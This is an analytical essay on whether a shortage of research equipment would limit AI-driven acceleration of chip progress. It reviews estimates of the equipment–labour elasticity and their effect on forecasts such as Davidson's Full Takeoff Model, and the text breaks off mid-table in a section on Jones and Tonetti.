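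Progress keeps accelerating as long as 1% more AI labour raises the research input by more than 1/r percent, or 0.2%. This gain is 0.7% at the start, but it shrinks as AI labour outgrows equipment, and the acceleration ends when it falls to 0.2%.

| Equipment elasticity | Growth in AI labour before the acceleration ends | Peak rate of progress, relative to the start | Time to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
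| 0.5 | 9 times | 1.7 times | 4 years |
| 0.67 | 87 times | 2.9 times | 6 years |
| 0.8 | 7,600 times | 8.5 times | 7 years |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | Infinite after about 5 years |

The times are too short because the calculation ignores factory delays and assumes that companies can replace all their chips at once. The differences between the rows are more informative. At an elasticity of 0.5, the chip loop runs out before the pace of progress doubles. At 0.8, it also runs out, but only after an acceleration that most people would call an explosion. Whether a low elasticity prevents explosive growth therefore depends partly on how much acceleration counts as explosive.

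Now let the stock of research equipment grow. When cognitive work becomes very plentiful relative to equipment, the CES function approaches

F/F₀ = s^(1/ρ) × K/K₀

The elasticity still affects the level of research through s^(1/ρ), but the research input now grows exactly as fast as equipment. In the long run, then,

g_H = r_H × g_K

where g_H is the growth rate of chip performance per dollar and g_K that of research equipment. If equipment grows by 5% a year, chips improve by 5 × 5% = 25% a year. That is slower than the historical 35% a year for transistor counts. Unlimited AI engineers would make chips permanently better than they would otherwise have been, but they couldn't keep chips improving even at the old rate unless companies built laboratories faster.

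Any elasticity below 1 eventually gives the same 25%, though this might take a very long time. At an elasticity of 0.5, equipment accounts for 81% of research costs once the ratio of AI labour to equipment has risen tenfold. At 0.8, the same rise brings equipment to only 43% of costs, and its share passes 90% only after the ratio has risen nearly 200,000-fold. Growth would probably reach physical limits before then.

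### Can better chips pay for more equipment?

The 5% is an assumption, and AI could raise it by making the whole economy richer. Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of output, invests 24% of output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Investment adds 8% to the capital stock, so after wear the stock grows by 3% a year. If unlimited cognitive work raised output fourfold, as Davidson estimates, investment would add 32% and the stock would grow by 27%. If research equipment grew as fast as other capital, chips would improve at a continuously compounded rate of 135% a year, or nearly fourfold.

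However, Davidson's estimate treats manual work as part of capital, so the number of people who install and run the machines would also have to grow by 27% a year. Without robots, it couldn't grow that fast, and manual labour would become the scarce input.

Even with robots, growth would stop accelerating. Once cognitive work is abundant, output is proportional to capital, so better chips no longer raise output. The economy still reinvests the same fraction of output, so capital grows at a constant rate, though perhaps a very high one.

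This changes if equipment becomes more productive. Let B be the output that one unit of capital yields. If the economy invests a constant share of output and equipment does not wear out, capital grows at a rate proportional to B. If research raises B, then more capital brings more research, which raises B further and makes capital grow faster. For any positive returns to research, output in this model becomes infinite in finite time, however poorly thinking substitutes for equipment.

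The singularity could take a long time to arrive. Suppose capital grows by 5% a year at first and equipment limits research throughout. With returns of about 0.32, the estimate for the whole economy, the singularity comes after almost 80 years. With returns of 1 it comes after about 31 years, and with returns of 5, as for chips, after about 9 or 10. So if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, its exact value could matter less for explosive growth than the productivity of the machines that make other machines.

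The shortage of computing power that Whitfill and Wu study in AI software research is easier to overcome, because better chips directly increase the number of experiments that the same money buys. Better chips don't help a pilot line in this way, except where simulation can replace some of its work.

### Chip technology and chip production

Forethought's two hardware loops, chip technology and chip production, correspond roughly to these cases. The production loop also covers robots and the factories they build.

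For chip technology, Forethought starts with returns of about 3, after allowing for inputs other than human thinking. It doubles this to about 6 because better chips make it possible to train more capable systems as well as to run more of them. It then lowers the figure to about 4 because ideas get harder to find, and reduces it further, by an unspecified amount, because experts think the current way of making chips is near its limits. The result is still "comfortably above 1", so Forethought gives 65% odds that this loop alone could sustain accelerating progress.

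Forethought calls chip technology "virtual" because it counts only the cognitive work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. It lowers the returns from 5 to 3 to allow for equipment, but treats equipment as a fixed 40% share, which amounts to an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, with fixed equipment and returns of 5 to all inputs together, the loop would stop accelerating once AI labour had grown sixfold. Doubling the returns to account for more capable systems would raise this to about 13-fold. If the equipment elasticity is around 0.5, the 65% therefore seems too high unless new equipment arrives quickly.

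The production loop would supply new equipment. If robots can do all the work of building robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both, and growth no longer depends on the number of human workers. Any improvement in the robots then pushes the returns above 1. Scarce minerals could lower the returns, though Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages. Forethought gives this loop about an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

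The explosion condition follows the same logic. If AI and robots did all the work in goods production, f_Y would be 1, and any contribution from research, however small, would lift the sum above the threshold. In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research, they argue, would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

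Forethought also combines the loops by adding their returns, as the explosion condition does. It estimates about a 50% chance that software alone sustains acceleration, about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. The increases are modest because the loops can fail for the same reason. For example, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence helped little with research.

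These probabilities are judgements, not model outputs, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Forethought describes its analysis as a rough research note. But the order seems right to me for chips, because a low equipment elasticity is a serious problem for the technology loop and a much smaller one for the production loop, which makes the equipment that is lacking.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

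Adding machines doesn't always speed up research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

In Trammell's model, the elasticity of substitution between research inputs and the technology for dividing research among them is zero, so progress depends on whichever is scarcer. That technology could be an accurate simulator of a production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, or a system that coordinates thousands of AI agents.

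The ability to divide research can improve too, so the outcome again depends on how fast the scarce input grows. If this ability grows at least as fast as the research inputs, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If it grows more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology the research improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

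Trammell thinks replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time gain in this ability, because AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. However, copies of today's AI systems have similar biases, which he considers a severe limitation.

Nobody knows which of the three cases describes AI research, let alone chips. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see when adding agents stops helping. A comparable test for chip manufacturing would also have to show whether better simulators and faster tools can shorten a full factory run, which takes three months.

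## What evidence is there on the size of the elasticity?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the equipment elasticity for semiconductor research, so forecasters use estimates from factories, research in general and AI companies. These range from below zero, which is impossible in theory, to about 2.8, and none measures how easily engineers can substitute for lithography tools and test wafers.

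A direct estimate of the elasticity would need data on many chip companies over many years. Economists would look at how the amount of equipment per research engineer changed when engineers became more expensive relative to equipment. But chip companies rarely report research equipment separately, and much of it is also used for production. A new lithography tool can also print patterns that no number of old ones could, so it is hard to measure how the price of equipment has changed.

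American export controls come closer to an experiment. Since 2022 they have made advanced chipmaking tools scarce for Chinese companies but not for most of their competitors. If the Chinese companies kept up by hiring more engineers, that would suggest the elasticity is high. But China's government has also spent heavily on those companies, so it is hard to tell what any extra engineers contributed.

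### Factories and whole economies

The usual starting point is the elasticity between capital and labour in ordinary production. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, discusses Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI had used this figure to argue that a shortage of computing power would soon stop AI systems from speeding up their own improvement, but acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

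The range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole American economy comes from a 2020 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Knoblach and colleagues. It combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies dating from 1961 to 2017. Using the same data, Kemnitz and Knoblach found that estimates rise by 0.03 to 0.05 per decade as the underlying data become more recent, and they conclude that capital and labour are becoming easier to substitute. Over fifty years, that would add 0.15 to 0.24. Gradual changes in economists' methods could produce the same pattern, though, if the statistical controls don't fully capture them.

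Publication bias could distort these averages. An elasticity can't be negative, so a researcher who gets a negative value may assume something went wrong and not report it, while an equally large error in the other direction looks reasonable and gets published. If this happens often, the published average is too high, and the true value could be below 0.45.

Most of these studies also cover a narrow range of conditions. According to Forethought, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in them, whereas AI could raise it a thousandfold. Over a twofold range, the elasticity is hard to estimate from output alone, because doubling labour raises output by similar amounts whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2, and other influences can easily hide the difference. Prices are more informative, because at an elasticity of 0.5 companies would double their labour per unit of capital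 only if labour's relative price fell by 75%, whereas at an elasticity of 2 a fall of 29% would be enough.

Even a perfect estimate for factories might not apply to research. A factory has to make each washing machine, however clever its engineers are, but a research team can sometimes reason its way to an answer and skip the experiment. Similarly, Forethought argues that estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research, because researchers can run smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early.

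### Research capital and researchers

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates that the elasticity for research itself was 0.7 to 0.8 in the United States between 1968 and 2019.

They measure research output by new patent applications. They count scientists, engineers, technicians and related workers as labour, and use their hourly wages as its price. The price of capital is the real interest rate plus a 15% annual depreciation rate. They then fit two equations together: a CES function that explains the number of patent applications, and the condition for minimising research costs, which links spending on each input to its quantity.

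Growiec and colleagues conclude from the results that research capital is essential, and that more researchers can't make up for a lack of it. Bloom and colleagues had argued that ideas are getting harder to find, but Growiec and colleagues think the real problem may be that researchers lack the capital they need to find them.

This estimate is less close to the equipment elasticity than it sounds, because the capital in their data is not mainly equipment. They build it up from official figures for R&D investment, which in the American national accounts cover all R&D spending, including salaries. Adding up that spending over the years, less depreciation, gives something closer to a stock of past research than to a stock of laboratory machines. The estimate may therefore mostly describe how well today's researchers can make up for a lack of earlier research. That is also a kind of bottleneck,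 but a different one from a shortage of equipment, such as a fully booked pilot line.

### Why the same data can fit different elasticities

Even with better data on equipment, it would be hard to tell whether equipment and engineers are substitutes or complements. When a company gives each engineer more equipment, it may be using machines to replace expensive engineers, which suggests that the two are substitutes. Or its engineers may have become more productive, perhaps because of better software, and need more machines to keep them busy, which suggests that the two are complements. The company's accounts could look the same in both cases.

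To write this down, let E_K be the efficiency of a unit of equipment and E_C the efficiency of a unit of cognitive work. The condition for research at the lowest cost then becomes

ln(K/C) = σ × ln(p_C/p_K) + (σ − 1) × ln(E_K/E_C) + constant

Economists can measure the input ratio and the relative price, but not the efficiencies. Their estimate of σ therefore depends on what they assume about the efficiencies, unless σ is exactly 1, in which case the second term disappears. They can't solve this identification problem without assuming something about how the efficiencies changed over time, a result known as the Diamond-McFadden impossibility theorem.

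Estimates of the elasticity can depend heavily on how fast each input is assumed to become more efficient. In the data of Growiec and colleagues, research capital per researcher grew by an average of about 1.3% a year, and researchers' real wages by about 0.85%. If both inputs became more efficient at the same rate, and we ignore changes in interest rates, the elasticity is 1.3 divided by 0.85, or about 1.5, which makes the inputs substitutes. But if researchers' efficiency grew 3% a year faster than that of capital, the same averages give an elasticity of 0.79, which makes them complements.

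Growiec and colleagues tried several assumptions, fitting them to year-by-year data on patents as well as inputs and prices.

| Assumption about efficiency | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and capital improve at the same steady rate | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Only researchers improve, at a changing rate | 2.53 | 0.92 |
| Each improves at its own steady rate | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Each improves at its own changing rate | 0.99 | 0.17 |
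| Researchers improve steadily, capital moves in waves | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| As above, with capital's share estimated instead of set at one third | 0.76 | 0.06 |

They prefer the two versions with waves because these fit the data much better. In most of the other versions, the errors drift for long periods, which suggests that those versions leave something out. The waves also imply a plausible history, in which the efficiency of research capital fell until the early 1980s, rose while laboratories were adopting computers, and stopped rising around the time of the 2008 financial crisis.

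Still, a wave can match many slow swings in the data, whatever caused them. The standard error of 0.02 is calculated as if the wave were correct, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty. On this evidence, an elasticity below 1 seems more likely than not, but 0.79 is not a precise estimate.

### Computing and scientists in computer vision

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) compares individual research projects in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, and uses no prices. Its main estimates cover 136 results published between 2012 and 2021, 96 in classifying images and 40 in finding objects in them. For each result, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson measured how much it improved on the usual baseline, how much computing it took and how able its authors were. To measure ability, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers to predict citations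 and journal quality from the authors' records.

The estimated elasticity between computing and scientists is very close to 1, and slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data. Comparing projects from the same year reduces the identification problem, because general improvements in chips and software affect all of them. But projects can still differ in efficiency. A team with more computing may also have better tools or data, which its members' publication records won't capture.

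The result is also less precise than it looks. Besiroglu and colleagues used an approximation of the CES function that is accurate when the elasticity is near 1. They estimated the elasticity from how much progress a project loses when its inputs are out of balance, and this loss is small. By their estimates, 1% more computing raises the rate of progress by about 0.15% to 0.18%, and 1% more human ability raises it by about 0.3%. With these values, a project with ten times as much computing per scientist as the reference project would progress only 10% to 13% more slowly at an elasticity of 0.5 than at an elasticity of 1. Luck probably causes larger differences than this between projects.

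The study's data also include only published successes. Many papers don't report how much computing they used, and ideas that failed for lack of computing rarely appear in papers. The study supports an elasticity of 1 as a reasonable assumption for small AI experiments, but it doesn't rule out 0.7.

### Two answers from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity at the companies that build the largest AI models. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combine estimates of staff numbers with wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites, and take the price of computing from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used.

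The first estimate uses all the computing power used for research as its measure of capital. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies increased computing per employee by more than enough to offset the lower price, so they spent a growing share of their money on it. Companies behave like this when two inputs are substitutes. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data.

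Then they measure capital by the number of frontier-scale experiments, which are experiments about as large as the training of the company's biggest model. If the biggest model takes ten times as much computing as before and computing costs half as much, each such experiment becomes five times as expensive. By this measure capital became more expensive relative to staff, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if the two were complements. The equation becomes

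ln(research compute/staff) = σ × ln(wage/price of computing) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates differ because training runs grew so fast. The estimate for total compute is the better guide if small experiments reveal what will work in a large model, and the other estimate is better if researchers must test ideas at nearly full size.

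The data don't justify much confidence in the frontier-scale estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier-scale experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

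When research compute is always a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate then depends only on how staff numbers varied with relative prices among observations with the same training compute. Staff numbers hardly varied at all, so the estimate is near zero. This result doesn't show whether a company with more researchers could have managed with fewer experiments.

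Whitfill and Wu also point out that adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate if the version with total compute is right. A change would normally be a good reason to distrust that version. But any error in their figures for training compute enters both sides of the equation, which by itself would tend to lower the estimated elasticity.

They repeated both estimates with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

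| Variation | Total research compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using only wage differences that follow local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A change in how Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices lowers their estimate for total compute from 2.58 to 0.89, from above 1 to below it, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. Their estimate from 2020 onwards is also statistically compatible with 1. The evidence that computing and researchers are strong substitutes is therefore much weaker than the main estimate suggests.

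Accounting for better algorithms would also lower the high estimates. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper and computing per employee rises 380-fold, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. If algorithms also become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments with models of a given ability. Effective computing is then 100 times cheaper and each employee has 3,800 times as much of it, so the elasticity is only 1.79. This correction moves any estimate it affects towards 1. It doesn't affect the frontier-scale estimate, because better algorithms make research and training more efficient to the same degree.

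The data may greatly understate the amount of computing. One critic calculated that the figures imply research computing worth about $30 million at OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, but the company reportedly spent around $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. The estimate depends only on changes, so an error that stayed proportional over the years wouldn't affect it, but it isn't clear that this one did.

### Does the growth of computing rule out low elasticities?

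Another argument against low elasticities uses history instead of regressions. By one rough estimate, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the number of researchers working on the most advanced systems has grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, this uneven growth should have made one of them almost worthless.

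Suppose that computing and researchers matter equally today and that computing per researcher has risen ten-thousandfold. The table shows how much 1% more researchers would have added to the research input in 2012.

| Elasticity | Gain from 1% more researchers today | Gain in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 0.83 | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A few able people made a great deal of progress in AI around 2012. That makes an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.7 hard to believe, because at those values hiring a good AI researcher then would have been close to pointless. Companies also spent a larger share of their budgets on computing as it became cheaper, whereas they would have spent a smaller share if computing and cognitive work were complements.

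One reply is that the price of computing fell by orders of magnitude too, so companies would have bought much more of it per researcher at almost any elasticity. This explains the rise in computing per researcher but not computing's rising share of spending. A better reply is that researchers may have become far more efficient, in which case effective labour grew much faster than the number of people. This is the identification problem again, so the argument isn't conclusive.

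Davidson finds the argument fairly convincing when capital means total compute. He concludes that a simple CES function of this kind should use a ρ above −0.2, which is an elasticity above 0.83. But he thinks the argument works less well against the version with frontier-scale experiments. He guesses that the number of such experiments a company can run has fallen a little over the past decade, while the number of researchers has grown about a hundredfold. After allowing for duplicated work and lower average ability, he estimates that effective labour has grown only about tenfold.

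A tenfold change is too small to make either input worthless. If researchers and experiments start with equal weight and the elasticity is 0.7, researchers still have 27% of the weight afterward. This seems consistent with the behavior of AI companies, which pay very high salaries and whose researchers keep asking for more computing. Both inputs must therefore still be valuable.

But the frontier-scale version is also hard to reconcile with this history. If algorithmic progress depends on frontier-scale experiments, and the number of those experiments has fallen, progress should have slowed. Forethought argues that it hasn't, and that researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of a company's computing power.

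Another argument against strong complementarity involves a hypothetical company with as much computing as OpenAI but whose researchers think ten times more slowly. If frontier-scale experiments and researchers are strong complements, this company would have little use for more computing, because its staff couldn't keep up with the experiments it can already run. But it could still use more computing to run each experiment at a larger scale or to search through possible designs automatically. Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest such argument, though not a decisive one.

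His own best guess for AI research is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He based this partly on how much faster AI research could go with unlimited cognitive work but no extra computing. He judged a limit below tenfold implausible, and if both inputs have equal weight, a limit of at least tenfold requires an elasticity of about 0.77 or more.

A small survey that Forethought cites supports similar reasoning. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. With equal weights on capital and labour, even unlimited labour could not speed up research sixfold if the elasticity were below about 0.72. So either the elasticity is higher than that, or better researchers speed up research in a way that more labour cannot.

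These numbers depend on capital's share as well as on people's guesses. With a 30% share, a tenfold ceiling implies an elasticity of only about 0.66. Expert guesses are unreliable, particularly about a situation none of the experts has experienced. But the regressions also have to extrapolate to that situation, from data that include nothing like it.

### Which estimates apply to chips?

The estimates bear on different parts of hardware research, and few of them bear strongly on any part.

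| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Relevance to chip design | Relevance to process development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis in Kemnitz and Knoblach | Capital and labour in the US economy | 0.45 to 0.87 | Low | Low to moderate |
| Growiec and colleagues | Past research spending and researchers | 0.7 to 0.8 | Low | Low to moderate |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Computing and scientists | About 1 | Moderate | Low |
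| Whitfill and Wu, total compute | Computing and staff | 0.9 to 2.8 | Moderate | Low |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier scale | Large experiments and staff | About 0 | Low | Similar problem, unreliable estimate |

Chip design resembles AI research in that engineers write code, run it on computers and revise it. Architects can test many ideas on small models of a circuit, much as AI researchers do on small neural networks. The estimates for total compute and computer vision are therefore the best available guide, and they suggest that an elasticity near 1 is a reasonable assumption. I would not go as high as 2.58 because that estimate changes so easily.

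Verification is a partial exception, because larger chips need more simulation, just as larger AI models need larger experiments. But most of the capital in chip design is computing power rather than equipment, so an error in the equipment elasticity affects forecasts for design less than forecasts for manufacturing processes.

In process development, short loops resemble small AI experiments, and full runs on the newest process resemble frontier-scale ones. Extra thinking can replace a lot of equipment if engineers can learn most of what they need from short loops and simulations, but much less if the important problems appear only in full runs. A study that counted all test wafers, the equivalent of total compute, could therefore find a higher elasticity than one that counted only full runs on the newest process.

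Some of Davidson's reasons for optimism about AI research don't apply to hardware research. Better algorithms let AI companies run more experiments on the same computers, but they don't let a chip company run more wafers through the same machines. Process engineers also can't shrink experiments freely, because a transistor has to be made at its actual size to show how it will behave.

An elasticity of zero is too pessimistic, because the virtual etching experiments at Lam Research and the long use of calculation in lithography show that thinking can replace some physical trials. They don't show how many it could replace if cognitive work increased a thousandfold.

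For process development, an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.8 seems the most defensible guess. It relies on estimates for other kinds of capital and a few examples from chipmaking, so values outside this range are quite possible. Even within the range, the ceiling on research output varies widely. With fixed equipment and a 30% equipment share, it is about 3 times the present level at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 120 times at 0.8.

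## How much do published forecasts change when the elasticity changes?

Forecasts of economic growth change a lot when modellers vary how easily some tasks can substitute for others. There is much less evidence on how forecasts respond to the elasticity of substitution between equipment and cognitive work in hardware research. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, that elasticity is not among the parameters that most affect how quickly AI takes over cognitive work. One likely reason is that his measure of takeover speed stops once AI can do every cognitive task, which is about when a shortage of equipment starts to matter most.

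### The 2023 forecasts

Davidson ran his model 10,000 times with different parameter values. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the median date at which AI could automate all cognitive work was 2045. The median takeoff, the time from AI that could automate 20% of that work to AI that could automate all of it, was 3.6 years. Open Philanthropy's published summary gives medians of 2043 and 2.9 years instead.

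The results varied widely around those medians. In the Open Philanthropy version, a tenth of the runs reached full automation before the end of 2029, while a fifth took until after 2070. The middle 80% of takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Davidson had already tested a more aggressive assumption in 2023, lowering the median computation needed to train a fully capable AI by a factor of 100,000. This moved the median date from 2043 to 2033 and shortened the median takeoff to 1.7 years. Someone who now expects full automation in the early 2030s is closer to the result of that test than to his headline result.

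### What speeds up takeoff in the model

Davidson's best guess is that training an AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of them. How long it takes to cross this gap depends on three growth rates, which add up:

growth of training compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of chip performance per dollar + growth of spending

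The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run can rise quickly at first, which adds to spending. After that, Davidson expects spending to grow by about 22% a year and software efficiency by about 31%, before counting any help from AI. Chip performance per dollar would initially double every three years, or grow about 23% a year. Hardware research provides roughly 30% of this combined growth at that stage.

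With human effort alone, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years. Letting AI help with software research, hardware research and the production of goods shortens it to about five. If extra thinking were useless without extra equipment, AI would no longer speed up hardware research, but it would still speed up the other two. Takeoff would then last between five and 12 years, so this assumption could lengthen it by less than seven years.

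Davidson also varied each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranked seven as the most important for takeoff speed:

1. the computation needed to train a fully capable AI
2. the gap between that and the computation needed for 20% automation
3. how much researchers duplicate one another's work
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier it is to automate research than other work
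6. how much the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run

The list includes neither the elasticity between equipment and cognitive work in hardware research nor the corresponding parameter for goods production. The list is only a ranking, so it doesn't show how many years either would add or remove.

Goods production has little effect on takeoff. In the model, higher output speeds up AI progress mainly by paying for larger training runs. If economic growth rose from 3% to 7% a year, spending on those runs would grow four percentage points faster, which is small compared with total growth of about 75% a year.

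Equipment matters little at first because cognitive work hasn't yet outgrown it. Davidson's formula implies that automating a fraction f of research tasks can raise total cognitive work to at most 1/(1 − f)³ times its original level, even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks. The exponent of 3 comes from his task elasticity of 0.67 and the assumption that researchers move to the remaining tasks. The table combines this maximum with the earlier CES function, keeping equipment fixed at a 30% share.

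| Tasks automated | Maximum cognitive work | Research input, equipment elasticity 0.5 | Research input, equipment elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 times | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 8 times | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 75% | 64 times | 3.2 | 11 |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 3.3 | 31 |

The equipment elasticity hardly matters at 20% automation, but at 90% it changes the research input by a factor of nine. By then, though, takeoff is nearly over, and software research, which needs no laboratories, has also sped up a lot.

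Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AI workers with no additional capital could speed up hardware research about 100-fold. With a 30% equipment share and no duplicated work, that implies an elasticity of about 0.79, near the top of the 0.5 to 0.8 range suggested above for process development. In the same passage, he puts the ceiling on GDP at about six times its present level, somewhat above the fourfold figure he uses elsewhere.

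His optimism about equipment matters in the last years before full automation. This table gives the median doubling times from his runs, in years.

| Time before full automation | Chip performance per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A doubling time of 0.3 years is less than four months, hardly longer than it takes to make a chip in a factory. Davidson warns that the output figures are probably too high because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI. The figures for chips look doubtful for a similar reason, and a lower equipment elasticity would reduce them directly.

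### Criticism of the model and its tests

Epoch AI, which programmed the model and ran the simulations, describes the parameter-importance analysis as "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* and recommends the 10,000 random runs as the better summary. But those runs vary everything at once, and many of the parameters are correlated, so the medians don't show the effect of any single elasticity.

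In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer objected to changing one parameter at a time, because a parameter can seem unimportant at the default settings and matter a lot at others. The reviewer asked Davidson to average each parameter's effect over many values of the other parameters, and to test parameters in pairs.

How important equipment appears in a test of the equipment elasticity depends on the test's default assumptions. Equipment would seem to hardly matter if the default were slow automation, but to matter a lot if it were abundant AI labour.

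In published experiments with the duplication parameter, the effect of the same change depended on the other settings. One reviewer thought Davidson had greatly underestimated duplicated effort and changed the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1. With the best-guess settings, this moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2045. Another reader repeated the test with more aggressive settings and found a delay of only two or three years.

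A different critic examined the code and found that making the hardest tasks harder to automate can make the easiest ones easier. The code spaces out the computation requirements for all levels of automation according to the gap between 20% and 100%. If someone raises the requirement for full automation by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the requirement for 5% automation falls by a factor of about 12.

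This matters because Davidson assumes that investors rush into AI once it can do 6% of tasks. In the critic's example, making the hardest tasks harder brings that investment boom forward by about two and a half years. When the critic changed the code to keep the requirements below 20% the same, takeoff took 11 years instead of 8.6.

Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they are probably closer together below it too. That seems a reasonable default when nothing else is known. It is less convincing if there is a specific reason to think the last tasks are hard, such as a need for experience on particular factory machines, because that reason does not apply to the easy tasks.

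The same critic questioned one of Davidson's general conclusions, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation comes sooner because weaker AI systems have more time to help with research. The critic got the opposite result by widening the gap, lowering the elasticity between research tasks from 0.67 to 0.44, and preventing AI systems from making up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. This is the clearest published example of a substitution parameter helping to reverse one of the model's conclusions. But the critic changed three things at once, and the elasticity was between research tasks, not between cognitive work and equipment.

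Davidson also suggests lowering the task elasticity to represent new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. The critic objected that this makes one number stand for two things. New tasks would also keep changing the amount of computation needed for full automation as they appeared. This is a good reason not to read Davidson's task elasticity as purely a measure of substitution.

In answer to an early question about bottlenecks, Davidson pointed out that his CES functions already make takeoff slower than a Cobb-Douglas model would. The reviewer's wider doubt was about the shape of the formulas. For example, Davidson multiplies computing power by software efficiency, but the reviewer cited evidence that better AI architectures help more as training runs grow. If so, one such advance could be worth about 150 times more at the scale Davidson assumes for full automation. An error of that size would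 matter more for takeoff than any plausible correction to the equipment elasticity.

The reviewer suggested running the model from 2012 to see how well it would have predicted the next ten years, but acknowledged that Davidson had probably chosen some of his parameters to fit that period. Even a successful test would provide little evidence about equipment, because AI did very little of the cognitive work in chip research during those years.

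### Past automation and weak links

Substitution in the production of goods affects economic growth much more directly than it affects takeoff speed. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a model in which people or machines can do each task. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so companies use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so slowly improving tasks are "weak links" that hold back the rest.

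They start with growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. Their main equation is

productivity growth = z + h + s_K × (m − h)

where h is how fast people get better at their tasks, m is how fast machines get better at theirs, s_K is capital's share of income, and z covers other improvements. The moment at which a machine replaces a worker adds nothing, because companies switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, when the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

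To separate people's improvement from automation, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines have taken over human tasks. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when companies automated them. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

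When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them, which makes workers look more productive even if they haven't improved. In the model, this effect equals x/(1 − σ), where x is the yearly automation rate. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it is 2.4% a year, slightly more than all the measured growth in labour-augmenting productivity (2.3%). The combined contribution of z and h must therefore be about zero, which implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points faster per year than people.

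Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because capital's share of income would have fallen to nearly zero. The following table gives their results for private business under other assumptions, all of which are lower bounds.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
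|---|---|---|---|---|
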